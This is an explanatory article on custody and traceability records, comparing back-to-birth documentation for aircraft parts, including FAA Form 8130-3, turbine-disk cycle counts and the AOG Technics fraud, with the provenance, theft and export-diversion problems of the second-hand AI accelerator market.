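# Back-to-birth records for aircraft parts, the AOG Technics fraud, and custody records for resold AI chips

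## What a custody record has to prove

A custody record shows who has held an item, from its maker to its present owner, and what they did to it. Buyers of second-hand equipment depend on these records when inspection alone cannot establish an item's history. Aviation has relied on them for decades. More recently, a second-hand market has developed for AI accelerators, the processors (mostly data-center GPUs) that train and run AI models, and its buyers face many of the same questions as aircraft engineers.

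Suppose an airline's engine shop needs a turbine disk, the rotating wheel that holds an engine's turbine blades. A broker, who buys and resells parts without making or repairing them, offers a used one with 6,300 flights on it and sends a folder of scanned documents. The shop has never dealt with this broker. A small cloud company is offered eight used Nvidia H100 accelerators by a broker it doesn't know either, who sends a spreadsheet of serial numbers and describes the chips' condition only as "lightly used". Neither buyer can decide by inspection alone. An inspector may find a crack in the disk but can't determine how many flights it has made, and a chip that passes a test today may have spent three years at full load in a hot room.

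Offers like the second are now routine. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for GPU capacity, opened a venue for used H100s and the older A100s in July 2026 and reported requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Philpot estimates in *Used GPUs for AI*, a vendor's market survey, that a used server with eight H100s costs $150,000 to $180,000, against about $500,000 for a new B300-generation server. Nodestream (2026), a dealer that opened its own marketplace in August, says the trade still runs largely on broker relationships. It also says it checks provenance down to the serial number, but its announcement doesn't explain how.

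### Five separate claims

The folder and the spreadsheet each contain several claims, and a buyer has to test them one at a time.

| Claim | Question | Turbine disk | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which item is it? | Part number and serial number | Model and serial number |
| Origin | Who made it? | The engine maker or its subcontractor | The chip maker, and the company that built the server |
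| Condition | Is it new, used or repaired, and how worn? | Flights flown against the limit; repairs | Hours under load; repairs; test results |
| Custody | Who has held it? | Airlines, leasing companies, repair shops, brokers | Cloud companies, resellers, brokers |
| Location | Where is it, and where has it been? | The engines and aircraft that carried it | The country and the data center |

Any of these can be true while another is false. A genuine engine disk may have flown twice as many flights as its papers show. A stolen AI chip may be new, genuine and in perfect working order. From 2019 to 2023, the broker AOG Technics sold engine parts with forged certificates that gave buyers false assurance about both origin and condition, but many frauds need only one false entry.

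For accelerators, location matters most legally. The United States requires a license to export or re-export advanced accelerators, and servers that contain them, to China and Hong Kong, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Moving a controlled item to a buyer or country its license doesn't cover is called diversion. Because the rule covers re-export, a lawful first sale does not make the next one lawful. After a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, its maker, Gigabyte, said the machine had gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Both statements can be correct, and the authorities want to know how the server got from Malaysia to Shanghai. The US government counts 17 defendants in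 six separate chip-smuggling investigations, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* (2026) reports.

Theft is another reason custody matters, because a buyer who doesn't ask who last held the goods may be paying the thieves. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* (2026) puts the losses since June 2026 at more than $100 million. Stolen goods usually sell at a steep discount, but export controls have made this equipment sell at a premium. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* (2026) gives a black-market price in China of more than $1.1 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server that costs roughly $550,000 in the United States.

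Condition and identity affect a chip's value more directly. Nvidia's documentation gives no fixed warranty period for data-center GPUs, so a buyer has to check the coverage on each unit, as IntuitionLabs, a vendor's blog, points out. Wear is harder to establish. Philpot cites Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, during which 148 of 16,384 H100s failed in 54 days. That is about 6% a year, not the roughly 9% Philpot gives, and it comes from one company's fleet under heavy use. Nobody has a long enough history to say how an H100 will perform in its fifth year after four years of heavy use. A refurbished H100, which a reseller has tested and perhaps put under warranty, sells for 15 to 25 percentage points more than one sold as is, so sellers have a financial incentive to call a chip refurbished.

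### Kinds of part, and the people who handle them

Aviation offers a comparison because its parts have also passed through many hands for decades. AI accelerators have shorter working lives, but they can still be used for years. Philpot notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud did not retire some of its GPU machines until seven to nine years after Nvidia launched the chips. How much record-keeping an aircraft part needs depends on the kind of part.

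A rotable is a component, such as a fuel pump, that mechanics can repeatedly remove, send for repair and refit, often to another aircraft. Aviatize's *Rotables vs Consumables*, a software vendor's glossary, describes each unit as having its own serial number and a record that grows from manufacture onward.

A life-limited part must retire after a fixed number of flights, hours or days, even if it looks sound. The eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, defines the term in *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts* as any part with a mandatory replacement limit in its approved design, maintenance manual or instructions for continued airworthiness. Most of these parts are in engines, including the turbine disk on offer. The categories can overlap. A landing gear, for example, moves between aircraft as a rotable and contains life-limited parts.

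The life a part has left under its limit sets its price, according to *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability* (2020) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. A disk that has flown 6,300 flights is worth far less than the same disk with 2,300, and measuring the metal can't show how many it has flown. Buyers therefore usually want a back-to-birth record, which documents custody and use without a gap from manufacture to the present. This is a market custom. US and EU law require operators to know a part's current life status, but don't require the unbroken history behind it. European regulations do not use the term "back-to-birth", according to *Is there any European requirement to maintain the back-to-birth traceability* (2021) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

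Bolts, seals and similar non-serialized parts carry a part number but no individual number, so bolts from the same batch have identical markings. For standard parts like these, EU rules published by EASA require evidence that traces the part to the applicable standard, but not a history of the individual part.

An accelerator most resembles a rotable because it has a serial number, technicians move it between servers, and a repair shop may work on it. But no regulator requires it to be retired after a set number of hours, so nobody has a legal reason to count them.

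Several parties write or pass on these records, and their interests differ. The maker can vouch for a part's origin. The airline that flew the part knows how often it flew, and a repair shop can certify the work it did on a given day. A broker knows very little first-hand beyond whom it bought from and sold to, and passes on other people's documents for the rest. According to IATA, airlines want cheaper used parts, leasing companies want paperwork that will not delay a later sale, makers would rather sell new parts, and traders want to buy low and sell high.

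The airline or repair shop that installs a part is responsible for deciding that it is airworthy, meaning that it matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The installer is fairly free to choose how to establish this. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Back-to-Birth Traceability is STILL NOT a Legal Requirement* (2019), a bulletin from the distributors' trade body, lists invoices, shipping tickets, the maker's packaging and physical inspection among the evidence that installers have long used. A custody record is one kind of evidence for the installer's decision, and a cloud company with a used H100 is in much the same position as the installer.

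### Signing a record and checking it

A paper document shows who issued it with a logo, a stamp or a signature. The Aviation Suppliers Association recalls a counterfeiter in the 1990s who copied the logo of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney but printed its eagle upside down. Most forgers are more careful, and the association thinks bogus paperwork is now much easier to make than bogus parts.

A digital signature lets people check a record by calculation instead of by its appearance. The signer keeps one number, the private key, secret and publishes a matching number, the public key. Software reduces the record to a short number called a digest and combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the record.

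A toy version with small numbers uses RSA, as many real systems do. Suppose the repair shop that took the disk out of its last engine writes this record: part 4471, serial 8053, 6,300 flights. To get a digest, the shop adds up all the digits, which gives 41, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 8. The shop's private key is 7, so it raises the digest to that power, 8⁷ = 2,097,152, and again keeps the remainder after division by 33. The result, 2, is the signature. The shop's public key is the pair 3 and 33. The buyer raises the signature to the power of 3 and gets 2³ = 8, which matches the digest the buyer computes from the record.

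If the broker changes 6,300 flights to 2,300, the digits add up to 37 and the digest becomes 4, but the signature still gives 8, so the check fails. To forge a matching signature, the broker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 4. With a modulus of 33, anyone can find it by trial (it is 16). Real keys of this type use a modulus of more than 600 digits, which makes the search impractical. Real digest functions would also catch a swap of 6,300 for 3,600, which this one misses because the digits are the same.

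A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact text, but not whether 6,300 was the right number when the shop's clerk typed it in.

The signature also doesn't show whose key it was. A dishonest broker can generate a pair of keys and put the repair shop's name on them. A certificate guards against this. It is a short record of the shop's name and public key, signed by a body with authority over the matter. The buyer also needs to know that this body's key is genuine, so certificates form a chain. An aviation authority might sign the key of its approvals office, the office might sign the repair shop's key, and the shop signs the record of the disk. The buyer checks three signatures but has to trust only the authority's key in advance. Engineers call this key the root, and the buyer must have obtained it by a reliable route before dealing with the broker.

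Keys leak and shops lose their approvals, sometimes years before their certificates expire. An issuer revokes a certificate by announcing, usually through a published list or an online service, that it no longer stands behind it. Revocation helps only buyers who check for it. Someone who checks the disk's record offline will accept a signature that a thief made yesterday with the shop's stolen key. The thief can also write any date into the record, so careful systems have an independent party timestamp each signature.

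An issuer registry is a database, kept by the maker or certifier, in which a buyer looks up a certificate or serial number. It shows current status only while somebody maintains it, whereas the signature on a record can be verified the same way in ten years, even if the repair shop has closed. But a seller could send copies of one genuine signed record with ten different disks, and the signature would pass every check. A registry that logs each change of owner can expose this, because the second buyer would find serial 8053 already registered to another airline. If the registry lists only what the maker produced, the second buyer would find nothing wrong.

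### Tying the record to the object

Signatures and registries protect the record. The buyer is paying for an object, and something has to connect the two.

The US case against three people accused of diverting servers to China shows how weak the connection between a record and the machine it describes can be. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already left for China when inspectors were due at a warehouse in Southeast Asia, and that the group had staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place. According to the Department of Justice, two men prepared for a Commerce Department visit by using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, which they put on the boxes and the replicas. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* (2026) notes that no court has established these allegations. But an inspector who compared such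 stickers with the sales records could have found that every number matched, even if the records had been digitally signed.

Other ties between a record and an object fail in similar ways. Lowyat.NET reports in *US$11.4 Million Worth Of NVIDIA Hardware Reportedly Vanished In California* (2026) that a Brazilian distributor found one of its stolen graphics cards on a resale site because the seller had left the serial number visible on the box. The number identified the box, so the distributor would have lost the trail if the seller had used a different one. A tracking application was following one of the server loads that vanished this year, worth about $10 million, but IBTimes UK reports that somebody had apparently falsified the coordinates. Thieves can be misled too. In September 2026, some of them stole a truck in Nvidia's livery that contained 20,000 pounds of sand, according to *Thieves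 stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026).

One way to judge the tie between a record and an object is by how much work it takes to move that tie to a different object. A sticker can be moved with a hair dryer. Moving an engraved number takes grinding and re-engraving, which may leave traces. Some accelerators contain a device key, a private key built into the chip, and moving that would require extracting it. US rules for life-limited parts allow ties of different strengths. A shop that removes a disk may keep a record under its serial number, hang a tag on it, or mark its life status on the metal, permanently or otherwise, and the record, tag or mark must go with the disk when the shop sells it. The shop may also mutilate the disk beyond repair, and then nobody needs a document to know that it can't be used.

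Non-serialized parts, such as bolts, have nothing on them that ties them to their papers. The Aviation Suppliers Association says this would make back-to-birth records for them hard to keep reliable, because nobody can easily prove that the papers belong to those particular parts. In practice, the maker's sealed and labelled bag links the parts to their papers until someone opens it.

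## A repaired component and its release certificate

The papers for a fuel pump can identify the individual unit, but they rarely cover its whole life. Buyers of a repaired pump rely mostly on one document, the authorized release certificate from the last shop that worked on it. The American version is Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Form 8130-3, and the European one is EASA Form 1.

### From one aircraft to the next

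Suppose a company flies its own business jet and a mechanic replaces the jet's leaking fuel pump. US law counts replacing a part as maintenance, so the mechanic must write an entry in the jet's maintenance record. Under section 43.9 of the federal aviation regulations (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations), the entry must include a description of the work, the date it was completed, and the mechanic's signature, certificate number and kind of certificate. The FAA (2025) wants enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the job to understand what the mechanic did and how, though a reference to the maker's manual can replace a long description.

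That entry stays with the jet. The leaking pump goes into a box, ideally with a removal tag recording who removed it, when, how and from which aircraft. Presenters at the Aviation Suppliers Association's *Quality Committee Meeting* (2026) warned that without this tag nobody can tie a part to an aircraft. But no US rule requires any document to follow a part from one owner to the next, as a lawyer noted in a column for Aviation Maintenance Magazine.

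The company sends the pump to a repair station, a shop that the FAA certificates under Part 145 of the same rules. The FAA says these shops often receive components without their maintenance records, and it wants them to give the owner a copy of the work order when that happens. The shop takes the pump apart, replaces a worn seal and tests the result. Under Section 21.9, the seal's maker needed FAA approval to produce it unless an exception applied, such as those for standard parts made to a published specification and parts that a repair station makes and uses up in its own repairs. Section 43.13 requires the shop to use materials good enough to leave the pump at least equal to its original or properly altered condition.

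By now the company has a replacement and sells the repaired pump to a broker. The broker adds an invoice and often a material certificate, an industry form on which a seller describes a part and its condition. US aviation rules require neither document. Some months later another operator buys the pump, and a mechanic there installs it in a second jet and adds an entry to that jet's record.

| Step | Record | US rule | Shortest lawful retention |
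|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Entry in the first jet's maintenance record | §§ 43.9, 91.417 | Until other work repeats or supersedes it, or one year |
| Repair | Work order and Form 8130-3 | §§ 43.9, 145.219 | Two years at the repair station; the owner's copy as for removal |
| Sale | Invoice and material certificate | No aviation rule | None |
| Refitting | Entry in the second jet's maintenance record | §§ 43.9, 43.13, 91.417 | As for removal |

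eCFR's *§ 91.417 Maintenance records* sets the owner's retention periods. Airlines follow a separate rule, § 121.380, and EU repair organizations must keep their records for three years. A shop may keep its copies longer. But if the pump sits on the broker's shelf for three years, the company and the American repair station may both have lawfully discarded theirs. If they have, the broker's folder holds the only copy, and an installer who calls the shop may not be able to learn whether the certificate is genuine.

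An owner must keep some records longer and give them to the buyer when selling the aircraft. They cover the current status of life-limited parts, the time since the last overhaul of anything with a fixed overhaul interval, and the status of airworthiness directives, which are mandatory safety orders. A pump sold separately comes with none of these records unless somebody makes a separate one for it, which the FAA says many owners do for convenience. The second operator needs the pump's overhaul and directive status for its own records, so it has a practical reason to insist on papers that the law didn't require the seller to provide.

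### Form 8130-3, block by block

The FAA revised its instructions for the form in September 2025 and put those for repaired parts and those for new parts in separate documents. For the repaired pump, the shop fills in the blocks like this:

| Block | Field | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Authority and title | Preprinted |
| 3 | Form tracking number | A unique number from the shop's own series |
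| 4 | Organization | The shop's name and physical address, not a post office box |
| 5 | Work order, contract or invoice | The work order number, and how many pages the shop has attached |
| 6 | Item | "N/A" |
| 7 | Description | Fuel pump |
| 8 | Part number | The number of the design |
| 9 | Quantity | Always 1 |
| 10 | Serial number | The number of this unit |
| 11 | Status/work | "REPAIRED" |
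| 12 | Remarks | The work, the manual and its revision, parts replaced, directives complied with |
| 13a–13e | Approval of new parts | Shaded out |
| 14a | Approval for return to service | A box for § 43.9, and another for a foreign authority's rules |
| 14b, 14d | Signature and printed name | The authorized person at the shop |
| 14c | Certificate number | The shop's FAA certificate |
| 14e | Date | The day the shop completed the work |

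Each issuer runs its own series of tracking numbers, so a buyer who wants to know whether form 20418 exists, and whether it belongs to a fuel pump, has to ask the shop named in block 4, which may not answer. The certificate number in block 14c is easier to look up, but a match shows only that the shop exists, since a forger can copy the number from any genuine form.

Part and serial numbers link the form to the pump. If the pump's markings have worn off, the FAA allows the form to serve as its primary identification, but the numbers on the form then cannot be checked against the pump. The FAA's remedy is for the shop to record the markings before it starts work and re-mark the part before it signs the form.

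Block 11 uses a small set of fixed terms. "Overhauled" means that the shop at least disassembled, cleaned, inspected, reassembled and tested the pump, repaired it where necessary, and brought it within service tolerances. "Repaired" means only that the shop fixed the defect, so the installer has to read block 12 to find out whether the pump still contains an old bearing. The FAA cautions owners that a part sold as "remanufactured" or "reconditioned" has not necessarily had the work required for "rebuilt", a term the rules define.

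Block 12 also lists any parts made under a Parts Manufacturer Approval, which the FAA grants to companies that make replacement parts, often in competition with the original maker. Some European airlines refuse these parts and want to know about them before installation.

The quantity of 1 matters because § 43.9 calls for a separate entry for each repaired item. For new parts, however, the FAA's instructions let one form cover a whole batch and allow anyone who owns or controls the batch to split it. Suppose a broker buys 500 new seals on one form and sells 200 to one airline and 300 to another. Each airline gets a copy of the form on which the broker has written the quantity, a tracking number for that portion, and the broker's name and contact details. The FAA permits splits until they add up to the original 500. But neither airline can see the other's copy, so neither would notice if the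 broker sent a third copy with another 400 seals from somewhere else. The FAA expects the person who splits a batch to keep a record, but in this case that person is the broker committing the fraud.

Makers of new parts may add barcodes, watermarks, QR codes or holographic stickers to the form. The FAA treats these as optional, and they cannot replace any required entry.

The certificate has no block for the pump's owner, past or present. Only the shop can use the work order number in block 5 to look up the customer. A genuine certificate is evidence of the pump's identity and its condition on one date, but the buyer has to establish custody from invoices and other commercial papers.

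### Who may sign it, and what the signature covers

The FAA allows certificated mechanics, repair stations and air carriers to issue the form after maintenance. Whoever signs it takes responsibility for the work meeting the maintenance rules. A broker is not authorized to issue the form and can only pass it on.

An FAA inspector, a designee (a private person whom the FAA authorizes to act for it), or an approved manufacturer with suitable procedures signs the release certificate for a new part. Designees can also certify a new part that is already at a distributor, provided they find that it hasn't deteriorated, so a broker who cannot sign can ask a designee to. The designee must have evidence that an approved maker produced the part. However, FAA officials told the Aviation Suppliers Association in June 2026 that they were seeing designees carry out improper checks, without the technical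 data or without being where the part was.

The FAA had tried to tie these certificates more closely to the maker. From November 2025 it required designees to enter the project number under which it oversees the maker. The association, which had already warned that distributors generally can't find out makers' approval numbers, raised the matter again. In January 2026 the FAA let designees enter just the maker's name.

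The signature does not authorize anyone to install the pump on a particular aircraft or engine. The shop that repaired it doesn't know where it will go, and a pump that suits one engine model may be wrong for another. No one may use the form as a shipping document, to release a whole aircraft, or for a part without an approved design.

The certificate also shows only that a part was airworthy when the signer issued the form, according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine, and the part may have been damaged since. If the broker drops the pump or stores it in a damp warehouse, the form doesn't change. A newer date doesn't always mean a newer inspection, because an issuer who has made a clerical error may send out a corrected form without looking at the pump again, as long as the new form cites the original and disclaims any statement about present condition. Issuers may also supply any number of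 copies, which they must mark as copies.

### When the law requires the certificate

An American operator buying the pump from an American broker has no legal need for Form 8130-3. The FAA recommends the form but describes it as optional for parts that move from one US aircraft to another. Section 43.9 requires a record of the same details, but a signed work order containing them would do. A reader of *Mid-Month Member Asked*, a newsletter from the repair stations' trade body, ARSA, worried that an auditor might fault a shop for issuing the form after the FAA cancelled the old combined instructions. ARSA replied that the regulations are the standard for any finding, whichever guidance a shop follows.

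The EU is stricter. Under rule 145.A.42, EU repair organizations must generally obtain an EASA Form 1 with a component, and EU manufacturers must issue one. The Aviation Suppliers Association calls this a closed loop and says US law has no equivalent. There are exceptions, such as standard parts, which need only a certificate of conformity from their maker.

Suppose the second operator is in Germany. Under the US-EU maintenance agreement, European authorities may recognize an American shop's Form 8130-3 for a repair only if the shop also held an EASA approval covering that kind of component when it signed. The shop then ticks both boxes in block 14a and adds its EASA approval number in block 12, which makes the form a "dual release". Without a dual release, the German operator would need another suitably approved shop to check and release the pump, even if the repair was perfect. The United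 States doesn't require an airworthiness approval to export a part, but the importing country may require one.

The agreement lets an American repair station release a component under EASA rules after fitting parts without the form, if the parts have other evidence of an approved maker and a conforming design, such as purchase orders, shipping documents, certificates or markings. According to the association, EASA representatives have said orally that they expect traceability back to birth in such cases. That is much more than the ordinary commercial papers the agreement gives as examples, and the association reports no written rule requiring it.

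In the United States, most of the pressure to provide a release certificate comes from customers. Each airline and repair shop decides which documents it will accept, and Aviation Maintenance Magazine describes these differences as a potential nightmare for distributors. Regardless of what the law requires, a broker has good reason to want a Form 8130-3 if the next buyer will ask for it.

### The installer's evidence

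Section 43.13 also applies to the mechanic who fits the pump to the second jet. The mechanic needs evidence that the pump is airworthy. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-62E, *Eligibility, Quality, and Identification of Aeronautical Replacement Parts* (2010), treats a maker's markings and commercial papers as possible evidence that an approved manufacturer made a part. The FAA's instructions to designees add certificates of conformance and material certifications from the manufacturer. Tests and calculations can also support the finding, so an installer could in principle accept a pump with no papers, but few operators have the design data and test equipment to do so.

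To accept an unused part, an installer mainly needs evidence of who made it, and then has only to check for damage or deterioration since it left the factory. For a repaired pump, the installer must establish who made it, how well it was last repaired and what has happened to it since. A genuine Form 8130-3 deals mainly with the repair.

Much of this judgment takes place at receiving inspection, after a part arrives and before it goes into stock. According to the Aviation Suppliers Association, the FAA's suggestions include reviewing documents, examining the part, testing it on a bench, and checking its packaging, preservation and shelf life. For the pump, an inspector would compare the part and serial numbers on the housing with blocks 8 and 10, check blocks 11 and 12 against the order, look for damage to the ports, and put the dates in order. If the overhaul ended before the pump came off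 the first jet, the inspector would have reason to stop before accepting it.

A briefing at the association's June 2026 meeting gave examples of what inspectors find. One serial number read 6250 in one place and 2650 in another, which pointed to a different aircraft. Other warning signs were an invoice dated before the purchase order, type that was sharper than the scanned page around it, and a "historical" letter whose file properties showed it had been created days earlier. The presenters also examined an actual material certificate that named three different manufacturers for the part, misspelled "traceability", and was dated October 2023, although the buyer had received it in August.

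These checks catch careless forgers, but the presenters expect generative AI to remove the spelling mistakes and mismatched fonts. They also concede that comparing documents and reading file data is not enough to expose a carefully forged set of records. Their preferred defense is knowing suppliers and buying from accredited ones. The advice is reasonable, but it comes from a trade body that runs an accreditation program.

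Asking the shop that supposedly signed the form is a stronger check, because a forger can imitate a document more easily than the shop's own files. The FAA advises issuers to keep a copy of every form for this purpose. But no US rule requires an installer to call the shop, and the telephone number has to come from somewhere other than the form. FAA officials have reported fraudsters who impersonate legitimate companies online and copy their photographs, logos and histories.

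An installer who doubts a part's origin, condition or paperwork can report it to the FAA as a suspected unapproved part. The agency opened 31 such cases from October 2023 to May 2026 and had substantiated 19. That is a small number for an industry this large, but it includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so a forged certificate that passed receiving inspection would not appear in it.

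### Why brokers need no license

American aviation rules cover people who make, maintain or operate aircraft and their parts. Brokers do none of these things, so they need no FAA certificate to buy and resell a pump, though fraud law applies to them as it does to any seller.

The gap drew attention in the 1990s, when prosecutors brought criminal cases against dealers in bogus parts and the industry argued over how unapproved parts were getting into aircraft. In October 1995, an FAA task force produced a plan for dealing with suspected unapproved parts, which is listed in the Aviation Suppliers Association's *FAA Publications*. The agency's next step on distributors was the *Voluntary Industry Distributor Accreditation Program* (1996), known as AC 00-56, which described a voluntary system in which the industry would oversee its own dealers. The system expressly included brokers, and the FAA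 hoped it would reduce missing documentation and improve traceability.

A distributor becomes accredited by adopting a recognized quality standard and passing an outside audit. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *FAA AC 00-56 Accredited Companies* lists the accepted standards as the association's own ASA-100, ISO 9001, and three aerospace standards from the AS9100 family. The FAA removed TAC 2000 from the accepted standards in 2024, and certificates under it lapsed in January 2025. Accreditation takes effect when the company appears in a public database, which the association manages for the FAA. The association also represents distributors and audits companies against its own standard.

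The association carried out 460 ASA-100 audits in 2022 and 851 in 2025, and the share with at least one finding rose from 56% to 80% before falling to 63% in the first five months of 2026. The association links the rise partly to more thorough audits, and says it needs to keep their strictness consistent across years and auditors. In 2025 the largest group of findings, 17%, concerned purchasing and control of suppliers. Some distributors had not evaluated their suppliers properly, and others had left traceability requirements out of their purchase orders. Supplier evaluations and traceability requirements are supposed to keep parts with forged certificates out of a distributor's stock.

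An audit of this kind checks whether a distributor has sound procedures and follows them. It doesn't authenticate the certificates in the files, and an accreditor had approved AOG Technics. Theft has exposed another gap. In January 2026 thieves diverted 12 containers holding 10,365 engine parts on their way to be scrapped, and the FAA fears that someone will offer them for sale. The association's standard explicitly requires only distributors that also do maintenance to keep unauthorized people out of storage. The association is now considering whether to require all distributors to secure their storage areas and the parts' documents.

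EASA also recognizes distributor accreditation, in its guidance on rule 145.A.42, which requires a Form 1, and the British and Chinese authorities have adopted it too. In the EU, accreditation therefore supplements a compulsory certificate. In the United States, both are optional, so a broker can trade without either as long as customers are willing to buy. The FAA has been working on a new revision of its circular, but the association has heard that the revision is being held up by concerns about the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the records federal agencies can demand. The changes the association has requested include rules for destroying scrapped parts and a definition of a "certified true copy".

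## A turbine disk and its back-to-birth record

A shop can fit new seals and bearings to a fuel pump and return it to service many times. It can't renew a turbine disk this way, because each flight wears the metal of the disk itself a little. A shop may repair small damage within the maker's limits, but the disk must still be retired after the same number of flights.

Under Section 33.70 of the US regulations, set out in the FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2022), the engine manufacturer must establish that number for every rotor or major structural part whose failure is likely to be hazardous. IATA explains that a disk has to come out before it can fail because an engine can't reasonably carry a spare.

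### Why flights use up a disk

When an engine spins up for takeoff, the blades pull outward on the disk and its rim heats faster than its center. When the engine shuts down, the load comes off. Each cycle strains the metal slightly, and after enough cycles a crack starts in a highly stressed place, such as a bolt hole or a blade slot. Engineers call this low-cycle fatigue.

The disk could fly on for a while as the crack grew, but the usual method for rotating parts doesn't count that time toward the limit. The FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009) defines the limit as the minimum number of flight cycles needed to start a crack about 0.030 inches long and 0.015 inches deep, less than a millimeter each way. The maker calculates this number from the expected loads and temperatures and supports it with tests on metal specimens, parts and whole engines.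 The FAA may then approve a lower number. Because the limit is a minimum, most disks presumably reach it without a crack, which is one reason an inspector can't work out how many flights a disk has made.

A flight cycle is one complete flight, from engine start to shutdown. In the simplest schemes, a one-hour flight and a ten-hour flight each count as one cycle. But operators can run some engines at different thrust ratings, and a disk may have a lower cycle limit at the higher ratings, where the engine runs faster and hotter. According to IATA, some makers also use formulas that can count more or fewer cycles for a disk than the number of landings.

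The limit assumes that the disk was sound when it left the factory. In a 2007 rule, the FAA traced most uncontained engine failures, in which fragments burst out of the engine, to flaws in the raw material or from manufacturing, operation or maintenance. A flaw that formed when the titanium was melted caused the DC-10 crash at Sioux City. When the authorities order special inspections of suspect parts, a buyer needs proof that the disk has had them, even if it has made few flights.

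### The papers in a full record

A turbine disk has no flight counter, so the operator counts the engine's flights and works out the disk's by subtraction. If an engine had made 9,000 flights when a shop fitted the disk and 11,000 when a shop took it out, the disk made 2,000 flights in that engine. The disk's total is the sum of its flights from every such stay, so one wrong figure carries through to every later total.

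IATA's guidance divides the supporting papers into three groups:

- **Birth documents** show that the disk left its maker new, with zero hours and zero cycles. Subcontractors deliver many disks to the engine maker in batches, without individual certificates, so IATA accepts an engine maker's delivery document if it lists the part and serial numbers.
- **Operator documents** come from each airline that flew the disk. When the disk leaves its fleet, the airline issues a status sheet, or "disk sheet", with the cycles flown at each thrust rating, the limit and the cycles remaining. An on-off log supports the sheet by listing each installation and removal, with the date, the aircraft, the thrust rating and the engine's total flights at the time.
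- **Shop-visit documents** include a status sheet from the start and end of every visit, even if the shop left the disk alone. If the shop modified the disk, it adds a release certificate.

When the disk changes operators, IATA also expects an incident/accident clearance statement covering the engine or aircraft it came from. The statement confirms that an approved organization has re-established airworthiness, whatever happened earlier, and that no parts came from a military source. It replaced an earlier statement that there had been no incident, because authorities disagree about what counts as one. IATA marks the new statement as mandatory in its list of papers, but says that no regulation requires it and that it adds nothing to the safety of the part.

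IATA designed a spreadsheet, the Life-Limited Part Movement History Sheet, to bring all this together. It has a row for the disk's production and for every installation, removal, change of operator and change in operating conditions, such as thrust. Each row gives the cycles used and remaining and names the supporting document. IATA wanted operators to start using it at the end of 2020 and didn't ask them to reconstruct earlier years. The sheet names the operators, but a buyer has to look in separate commercial papers to find out who owned the disk.

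The sample on-off log in IATA's guidance contains the kind of mistakes these papers can expose. Its imaginary engine enters a shop with 3,750 cycles and goes back on a wing two days later with 3,000. Earlier, it gains 5,000 flight hours between January 3 and June 30, 2016, a period of only about 4,300 hours. These are just slips in an illustration, but an inspector who found them in a real log would have to ask the airline to explain them.

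### A disk with one log missing

Suppose the disk in the broker's folder, serial number 8053, has a limit of 20,000 cycles. The folder records 6,300 flights, so the broker advertises 13,700 cycles remaining. Airlines A, B and C have flown it in turn. A and C kept complete records, but B has closed and nobody can find its log. C started its count from the figure B gave it.

| Period | Operator | Evidence | Cycles claimed | Cautious count |
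|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until June 30, 2014 | A | Birth documents, log, status sheet | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| July 1, 2014 to December 31, 2016 | B | Only the opening figure in C's log | 2,400 | 7,320 |
| From January 1, 2017 | C | Log, status sheet | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Total | | | 6,300 | 11,220 |
| Remaining from 20,000 | | | 13,700 | 8,780 |

The surviving papers prove that the disk was new when A received it and that A and C put 3,900 cycles on it. They also show that B's period lasted 915 days. The cautious count uses eight flights a day for that whole period, about three times the rate B claimed, and still leaves the disk with 8,780 cycles.

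This works only if B can't have made more than eight flights a day. An aircraft that hops between islands might make more. At twelve a day, the disk would have used 14,880 cycles and have 5,120 left. To choose between these figures, an engineer needs evidence of which aircraft B flew and on what routes.

Other papers might narrow the gap. Suppose B's engine visited a repair shop on December 31, 2015, and the shop still has a status sheet giving the disk's total as 3,600. Only 366 days would be undocumented, and at eight flights a day the disk would have 11,672 cycles left. The 3,600 would still be B's figure, because the operator issues the status sheet at the start of a shop visit, but B would have recorded it long before the broker had a disk to sell. If a leasing company repossessed B's aircraft, it could hire an engineering organization to certify the records in B's place. IATA's guidance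 allows this if the leasing company explains the circumstances in a letter.

The thrust rating could lower the estimate much further. FAA (2002) gives the example of a tail rotor blade that fits two helicopter models with different life limits. Once the blade has flown on the model with the lower limit, that limit applies to it permanently. If the disk's maker has a similar rule, and B might have run the engine at a rating with a limit of 15,000 cycles, the cautious estimate of remaining life falls from 8,780 cycles to 3,780. If B might also have flown twelve times a day, it falls to 120.

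A regulator might accept a cautious count for periods with missing records. *AMC M.A.305(e)(3) Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), allows "conservative methods" for these periods. The CAA, which kept the EU's rules on these records, also wants someone to endorse the supporting documents and wants operators to consider the design holder's advice on reconstructing the history.

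But a limit on the number of flights doesn't show what happened to the disk during them. The CAA's *GM M.A.305 Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system* lists hard landings, lightning strikes, rotor over-speed and long-term storage among the events that an aircraft's records might need to cover. If B's engine ran too fast on one flight, an estimate of flights per day would not reveal it.

### What the law asks for

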